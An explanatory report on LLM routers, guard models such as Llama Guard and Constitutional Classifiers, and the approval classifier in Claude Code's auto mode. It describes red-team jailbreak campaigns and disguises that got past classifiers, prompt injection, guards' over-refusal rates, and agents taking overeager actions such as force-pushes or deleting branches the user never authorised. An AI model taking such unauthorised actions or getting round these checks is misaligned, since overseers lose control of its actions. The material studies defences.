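In a larger comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found the same pattern. The five best methods differed by an average of only 0.22 points. Plain kNN ranked first or second on every benchmark. Even the best configurations were between 10.6 and 29.4 points below the oracle. Accounting for price did not separate the leading methods either.

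The oracle is a demanding standard because it is right whenever any model in the pool is, and in a large pool one model may be right by luck. Lu and colleagues tested for this on their own benchmark of nine models. They sampled ten answers per prompt and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap between routers and the oracle. A model could still be consistently right on some prompts for reasons that have no visible connection to the wording, and no router could learn those cases from the prompt.

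Lu and colleagues propose that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. That works for most prompts, because a generally strong model gets them right. It fails on prompts that at most three models can answer. These made up 14% of the nine-model benchmark but accounted for 65% of the distance to the oracle. The routers kept sending them to the generally strong models, while the models that could answer them were spread more evenly across the pool.

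More training does not seem to fix this. Lu and colleagues expanded the training set from 23,027 prompts to 302,371, used larger embedding models and trained those models along with the router. Together, these changes added an average of 1.24 points across eight router designs. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router part of an answer along with the prompt, which would make it more like a cascade and add some of the computation a cascade requires.

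### Per request, per group or always the same

None of the routers that Li and colleagues tested did as well as choosing the best single model for each dataset in hindsight. Much of routers' gain may therefore come from telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and code. A developer could get much of the same benefit from a short table that assigns a model to each subject.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, work out when the data justify a finer-grained controller. They compare one that always takes the same action, one that sorts requests into a few groups and takes one action per group, and one that decides request by request. A per-request rule can imitate the other two, so with unlimited data the best such rule would never do worse than they do. With limited data it can do worse, because it picks up chance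 patterns in the training examples.

The developer should first check how many requests have a better option than the best fixed action. If only 1% do, no controller can gain much. Next comes the number of labelled examples. For a controller that sends the share q of requests to a fallback, the number needed to tell whether it helps or hurts is about

n = 2α(1 − α) ln(2/δ) / (qβ²).

Here α is the AUROC of the controller's score, which measures how well the score separates requests the model gets right from those it gets wrong. β is the amount by which α exceeds the break-even AUROC, and δ is the acceptable chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. The break-even value is (L_a − L_r)/(L_w − L_r), where L_r and L_w are the losses from a right and a wrong direct answer and L_a is the expected loss from the fallback. An expensive or unreliable fallback raises the break-even value and shrinks β.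 Because β is squared, halving it quadruples the number of examples needed.

Grouping requires less from the data because it doesn't depend on the scores of individual requests. It helps whenever the best action for one group differs from the best action for the rest, and the developer needs only enough examples from that group to see the difference in average loss.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. On the three that involve questions, a small model could answer directly, take a second pass with extra context, hand the question to a larger model or abstain. The loss combined errors, cost and the harm from misleading answers. The formula used q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05.

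| Benchmark | Examples available | Examples needed | Loss, one fixed action | Loss, per group | Loss, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | does not apply | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 23 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about photographs) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.414 | 0.390 | 0.381 |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.755 |

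On SMS-Spam, only 0.9% of messages had a better option than answering directly, so there was very little to gain. Deciding per request worked best on the two image benchmarks, which had plenty of examples. On FOLIO, which had about a ninth of the examples needed, the per-request controller did slightly worse than a fixed action, while grouping helped.

The theory predicted the winner in all four cases, but that is a small sample, and the predictions were calculated from the same held-out data. A-OKVQA was nearly a tie. The formula also uses AUROC as a stand-in for the share of wrong answers among the requests sent to the fallback, so the required number is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A developer with a few hundred labelled prompts should probably start with the best single model and add groups only where the difference is clear.

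Having enough examples does not help a controller that lacks the relevant information. On 5,000 questions about text in photographs, a per-request controller that couldn't see the output of text-recognition software had a higher loss (0.860) than copying that output every time (0.846). A gate that used the software's confidence to decide when to copy lowered the loss to 0.821. Lu and colleagues gained only a little from 13 times as many prompts, possibly because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to predict which model will be right.

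### ChatGPT's router

The best-known router went into use on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 included a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how many answers were correct. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* stated that the company planned to merge the models into one.

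GPT-5's router broke on the first day and was out of service for several hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also announced changes to the router's decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often.

The outage changed neither model's weights. Altman didn't explain where the requests went, but the complaint suggests that the fast model was answering questions meant for the reasoning model. Suppose the fast model gets 50% of hard questions right and the reasoning model 90% (invented figures). If the router fails and everything goes to the fast model, accuracy on hard questions drops from 90% to 50%, as if OpenAI had replaced the reasoning model with a much worse one. ChatGPT did not clearly show which model was answering, so users could hardly tell a routing failure from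 a worse model. Testing each model on its own would not have revealed the fault. Operators can notice such a fault sooner by tracking the share of requests that reaches each model, and can limit the damage by deciding in advance where requests go if the router fails.

The outage explains only some of the criticism. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users resented losing control over which model they used and missed older ones. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that the real problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users and added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The news site The Decoder noted that users could now see which model had written an answer by pointing at the regenerate button.

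The router brought reasoning models to many more people. Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used one had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before the router, most people had evidently never chosen a reasoning model. The figures don't show how many of the extra requests needed a reasoning model.

OpenAI also used the router for safety. When part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, the router sent that part to a reasoning model, even if the user had been talking to a faster one. On October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and found that it handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model. From then on, if the user had selected Auto or any model without reasoning, the router sent those parts to GPT-5 Instant, which could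 reply sooner.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free and low-priced Go plans to the reasoning model. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI's release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gave the reason as maximising choice. OpenAI also told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays an unnamed source's claim that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The article adds that sending more requests to expensive models cost OpenAI money. These explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may well prefer the standard chat and use the product less when it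 is slow.

The formula that weighs accuracy against price leaves out waiting time, and Li and colleagues knew of no router designed to balance all three. In their estimates for one benchmark of conversational agents, Qwen3-Thinking and GLM-4.6 had similar accuracy and cost, but one took 262 seconds and the other 32. A router tuned only for accuracy and price could treat these two models as interchangeable.

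The withdrawal also ended the special handling of distress for Free and Go users, The Decoder reports. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored as well as or better than the reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including those on mental health. The change probably had a limited effect, because the router had already been sending these conversations to an Instant model since October. But these users now depended only on the default model's training, and no separate component could move them to another model if a later version handled distress badly.

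Paying users kept the router for longer, though it became less prominent. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes Auto as an option inside a settings menu by March 2026. In June, Plus and Pro users could choose whether Instant switched to deeper reasoning automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a setting that let companies on the Enterprise plan send Auto's reasoning requests to a smaller model. With that setting on, the same routing decision led to a different and presumably weaker answer.

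On August 6, 2026, OpenAI carried out much of its original plan to merge the models. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would give Plus and Pro users both instant answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider for the amount of thinking. Free users got a "Think" button. For the most part, users now set one model's effort themselves instead of having the router choose between two models.

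This arrangement was still broadly in place in late November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users pick a thinking level from Instant upwards, while Free and Go users get a smaller model and the Think button. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically when they select Instant. The guide does not mention routing for distress, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still does this for anyone.

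## How do guard models screen requests and answers?

Unlike a router, which picks a model to answer each request, a guard model decides whether any model should answer. Both learn from labelled examples. A router's labels can record facts, such as whether a model solved a maths problem, but a guard's labels depend on rules about what is allowed, which may differ between developers. A guard must also handle users who try to get past it.

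### Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta turned a general language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, into a guard. They objected that tools built to moderate online comments, the obvious starting point at the time, did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers, and that the tools' rules were fixed. Many later guards are built the same way as Llama Guard.

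The team first listed six categories of harm, such as illegal weapons and criminal planning, and described what is unacceptable in each. They then took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected and had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team (people who test AI systems by attacking them) labelled every prompt and answer. The team used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task) and the rest for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

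Llama Guard receives the rules, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. Its first word of output is "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer compares the probability of that word with a threshold. To train the guard to apply the rules it receives rather than memorised ones, the team removed the violated category from the rules in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

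Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts on the held-out examples, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) over all levels of recall. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that the guard had not trained on, it scored 0.626, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.588. The drop from 0.945 overstates the guard's decline, because random guessing scores the share of the test set that is harmful, which was 48% in Meta's data and is only about 7% in ToxicChat. Still, some of the drop probably came from unfamiliar prompts and a different set of rules, and both problems recur in newer guards.

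### Turning rules into training data

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write most of the training examples for their Constitutional Classifiers. The examples are based on a "constitution", a list of rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the permitted content, a classifier could learn to treat any chemical vocabulary as suspicious.

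A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests for every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. A second model removed accidental refusals. The developers then made more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these in known ways, and another model invented new attacks. They added ordinary requests and answers from contractors to keep false alarms down. The developers fine-tuned two classifiers on this material, one for requests and one for answers. Classifiers that were larger or trained on more data stopped more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

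The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The limits were 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), 5% on single questions from WildChat, and 5 points on OR-Bench (a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones).

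The prototype had much stricter thresholds. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 405 people invited to attack it spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is little evidence of how well a guard with a tolerable refusal rate would work. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. This figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions until they lost most of their harmful meaning. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, the request classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

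An improved version with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals that Anthropic usually quotes is for a version that covered only chemical weapons. That version's extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

### Reading the request, the answer or both

A classifier that reads an answer as it streams has to judge unfinished text, although its training labels describe the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, from each partial answer, whether the complete one would be harmful. Such a classifier can stop a 1,000-token answer at any of its 1,000 tokens, and the system can't undo a stop, so the highest score so far determines whether the answer is stopped. Training began with each token's own score and gradually shifted to this running maximum,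 because using the maximum from the start made training unstable.

Cunningham and colleagues handle the same problem differently in their 2026 system. When training its probe, they average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token can't stop an answer. They also give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless first paragraph of a harmful answer as harmless.

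The disguises that got attacks past separate request and answer classifiers also made the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

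Their remedy, a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair. They offset the increase by first running a check that needs less computation. Kramár and colleagues trace this idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose first stage quickly discarded the many regions without any. A guard's first stage can raise many false alarms, because the user never notices a request that the second stage clears. Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier that sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. This classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining computation, so they replaced it with a probe.

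One study compared four systems. It defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation (first system = 100%) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
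| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last system, the final score for a suspicious exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe's scores are less correlated with the classifier's, so one often catches what the other misses.

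The saving in computation is clearly large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last system adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is thinner because serious vulnerabilities are rare. Even if the last system were no better than the third, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts almost half the time. The combined results are better evidence that reading both sides helps, since testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts against the three newer systems and 13 in 695,000 against the old pair. However, the payment scheme and the guarded model also changed between tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one attack that works across all the forbidden questions, against the last system. Experts outside the paid programme did find some against the third, with substantial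 effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. The drop is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when the new system is compared with the older design as rebuilt for the table. The last system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

### Guards that read the rules at run time

Changing a trained classifier's rules means retraining it, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier. Llama Guard, an earlier model, was more flexible. On a test set that follows OpenAI's moderation rules, it scored 0.837 with its own rules and 0.872 when Inan and colleagues gave it OpenAI's categories and a few examples. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856.

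The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about whatever rules a developer supplies. They are open versions of Safety Reasoner, a guard model that OpenAI uses internally and trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict rules and uses a lot of computation to apply them, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the model.

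OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the guard received several sets of rules at once and got credit only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner succeeded 52.2% of the time, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3%, GPT-5's reasoning model 43.2%, and the general model from which OpenAI made the guard 32.5%. Low scores are expected because a guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated rule sets would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

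A developer can read the guard's reasoning, which helps when a rule is ambiguous. But the reasoning can contain invented material, including invented rules. Reasoning also adds delay, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what the reasoning model examines. It sometimes runs that model in the background and intervenes if the model finds a problem.

All this assumes that someone has picked the right rules, but an organisation may have dozens of sets for different tools and kinds of user. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard to read short descriptions of the available rules, fetch the ones that seem relevant, and then judge a record of an AI agent's work. Picking the rules raised its average score on six benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.2. The guard fetched the right set 99.4% of the time from a library of 10 sets, and 97.1% of the time from a library of 50.

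### Accuracy and delay in 2026

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on nine public benchmarks. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. It also measured the delay per input, with eight inputs processed at once.

| Guard | F1, requests | F1, answers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
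| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| WildGuard (7B) | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard (8B) | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasons before it decides, which takes about 270 tokens and most of a second. RealGuard does the equivalent work in its internal activations, without writing it out. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate small model produces one in another quarter of a second. Because that model didn't make the decision, the auditor can't be sure that its explanation gives the real reason.

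The two rows for Qwen3Guard show the same guard at two settings. The strict setting counts its middle label, "controversial", as harmful, while the loose setting counts it as harmless. Switching from strict to loose raises its F1 score on requests by 7 points and lowers its score on answers by 2. The effect on requests is larger than the differences among the best guards in the table, so a guard's F1 ranking depends partly on how closely its definition of harmful matches the benchmark's.

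### Unfamiliar prompts

A guard may also do well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the same or very similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. Many of the new prompts set a harmful request in a plausible professional context. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but did badly on the new prompts. The last column gives the share of all harmless prompts that each guard let through.

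| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Young recommends judging guards by how little their scores drop on new prompts, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose score dropped 6.5 points. This seems a poor rule, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful and a guard that blocked everything would have scored 93% on them. The two guards whose scores dropped least also blocked the most harmless prompts, about one in three. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B handled only about half of the harmful prompts correctly in either set, so its score had little room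 to drop. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new prompts, though. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. One possible cause is familiarity with the public prompts, though Young could not prove this. Another is disagreement about which prompts count as harmful. One published example from the new set asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many developers would want their guard to allow that question. The new set is also small, and one author designed it to find weaknesses.

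Later tests support the general finding. WildGuard caught 54% of Karne's indirectly worded requests, which came from a different author and had a similar effect. In the *RePolicy* comparison, guards built for chat judged records of agents at work. Qwen3Guard-8B scored an average F1 of 41 and WildGuard 37, roughly half their scores in the table of chat benchmarks. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an even steeper fall for one detector, from an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on another. But that detector looks for hidden instructions, and the second benchmark consists of harmful requests, so the detector may have failed because it wasn't built for that task.

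Guards with a simple first stage do particularly badly on unfamiliar prompts. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained simple classifiers that work mainly from the frequencies of words and letter sequences. On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the best classifier came within a point of a fine-tuned language model's F1, at about a fifth of the cost. On five collections outside the training data, the classifiers labelled 72% of attacks harmless with high confidence. The second stage never examined those attacks, because the first stage passed on only low-confidence cases. Sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to the second stage raised the system's F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573.

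Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, found that referring uncertain cases to a second guard can make screening worse. Their low-compute stage compares a prompt with clusters of known safe and harmful examples. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, it had an AUROC of 0.99 alone and 0.84 when it referred uncertain cases to WildGuard, because WildGuard was worse at those cases. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, referral raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.94, but 96% of prompts had to go to WildGuard. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the better guard for each subject in advance, which is the per-group routing described in the previous section.

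### From public benchmarks to live traffic

Even a benchmark that no developer has trained on may predict little about a product. ShieldGemma, a family of guards from Google, looks lax in one test and overcautious in another. In Young's test, the 9-billion-parameter version allowed 96% of harmless prompts but caught only 32% of harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, found that ShieldGemma models stopped safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Some of these reversals occur because a guard's rules differ from the benchmark's. The smaller ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.34 on HarmBench, worse than guessing, and Li, Liu and colleagues point out that its published categories don't cover some of the harms in that benchmark, such as copyright violations.

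How often a guard blocks harmless prompts depends on which harmless prompts the tester chose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often two guards blocked harmful prompts than harmless ones. With ordinary harmless prompts, the difference was 87 percentage points for the first guard and 80 for the second. With harmless prompts written to look suspicious, it was 22 for the first and 71 for the second. The guard that did better on ordinary prompts therefore did much worse on the suspicious-looking ones, which a hospital or a security firm would send often.

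A guard can also score well on benchmarks by recognising where a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses for its tests, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier trained on a mixture could do well by learning each dataset's style. To rule this out, the paper trains classifiers on all the datasets but one and tests them on the one left out. New kinds of misuse may not have a dataset yet. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) covers six new threats to one production system and takes its main test sets from that system's traffic, because three of the six had no public benchmark.

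The share of harmful prompts differs most. In Young's test, nearly two thirds of the prompts were harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82% of them and stopped 8.8% of the harmless ones. About 94% of the prompts it stopped were therefore harmful, and its F1 was 88. If only one live request in 1,000 were harmful, a guard with the same error rates would stop about 107 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped, and its F1 would be 2.

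*PGuard* (2026), a guard that scores answers as they stream, stopped an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of requests in real, harmless text traffic, depending on the version. At the higher rate, a company's chatbot would stop about one ordinary request in 20, and users would soon complain. These rates are 70 to 100 times the rate at which Anthropic's latest system refuses traffic, probably in large part because Anthropic's rules cover only a few kinds of weapon.

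A developer can measure false alarms by running a guard in shadow mode on live traffic and having people check a sample of what it flags. Misses are much harder to measure. In the example with one harmful request in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 requests the guard let through to find one it should have stopped.

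## How do approval classifiers decide whether an agent's action may run?

Guard models usually apply the same rules to every user. An approval classifier also has to work out what this particular user authorised and what the agent's proposed action would do.

The older method is to ask the user every time. Claude Code used to do this by default, and Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode has a classifier make the decision instead. Anthropic explained the design in March 2026, made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August, and had extended that to every plan by late November.

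### The route an action takes through auto mode

Suppose a user running Claude Code in auto mode tells it to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent first searches the project's files, which a fixed allowlist permits because searching changes nothing. It then edits a script in the project folder. This edit also skips the classifier, because the user can undo it with version control. Finally, the agent proposes a shell command that deletes every remote branch whose name matches a pattern. This command goes to the classifier, as do other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

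The classifier has two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes (block) or no (allow), and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the second stage receives the same text, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. Here the second stage should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the command is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

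In March 2026 the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model following a written prompt, so how readily it blocked actions depended on the prompt's wording. Telling the first stage to err on the side of blocking has the same effect as lowering a numerical threshold for blocking. The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs, and a few exceptions. It also explains how to interpret actions; for example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge what the script does. Users can edit the rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted systems.

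A gate can also learn from its user's approvals and denials. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype that uses them to update a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier. The test used two simulated users, one cautious and one permissive, with 20 decisions each, replayed three times. The permissive user's 95% approval rate led the system to stop asking for approval of low-risk plans, though fixed warning signs, such as security-sensitive files, could still trigger a check. This kind of gate adapts quickly, but if it is trained on people who approve 97% of prompts, it might just learn to repeat their inattentive approvals.

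When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. In March, Anthropic's system ended the run at that point if no user was available. Anthropic's *permission modes*, which describes the product in late November, says such runs now continue without the blocked action. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an unattended agent keep proposing bad actions.

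When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent receives the task as if a user had written it, so everything in the task looks authorised even if the user didn't authorise it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before handing it over. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and, if necessary, attaches a warning to the agent's report.

### What the classifier reads

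The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other operations it proposes). Auto mode hides the agent's other text from the classifier, along with the results of the tool calls, such as the contents of a file or web page.

Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its own action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. Hiding tool results protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The agent still reads that material, so a separate probe scans it first and adds a warning if it looks like an attack. A successful attacker has to get past the probe, take over the agent, and make it propose an action that the classifier approves without having read the attacker's text.

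Without the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier can lack context it needs. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made the name up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. In its tests, adding the prose and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

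Later versions restore some of the context without relying on the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. By November, the default classifier model was Claude Sonnet 5, and it also read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent.

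### Error rates when danger is rare

Anthropic's March article gives separate error rates for 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

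The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are not in the set, and the classifier may miss more of those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a repository's history. As of March, Anthropic had found no rewording of the prompt that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good. The November documentation requires the user to name the branch when allowing a force-push, so "you can force-push" alone does not count as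 consent.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions that need a decision is dangerous (an invented rate). Of 100,000 such actions, 100 would be dangerous. The first stage alone would stop 93 of these, along with about 8,500 harmless actions. The two stages together would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore prevents about 8,100 false alarms but lets ten more dangerous actions run, for a total of 17. About five out of six blocks would still be false alarms.

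The number of blocks doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Someone would have to read the actions to find out. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the software company Gusto reports that roughly 10% of its sessions included a block, which the article presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that rate if the classifier reviewed 26 harmless actions per session and had a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

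### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic's main evidence is a study of 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

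The study compared the two on each command, so it's possible to work out how often they failed together.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Because these testers were clicking through prompts, asking them to check everything the classifier allowed would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were not working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier, because a command that replaces an unrelated prompt has little to do with the user's request. Real overeager actions stem from that request, and this connection misled the classifier in March. The study is good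 evidence that people stop reading prompts after the first few dozen, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with an engineer who reads every command before a change to a live system. Anthropic still recommends that users review such changes themselves, and in March it called auto mode "arguably" a regression for people who already check each action carefully.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but has other weaknesses. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A grade of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

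However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if it were no safer. A fairer test would randomly assign the mode to similar sessions.

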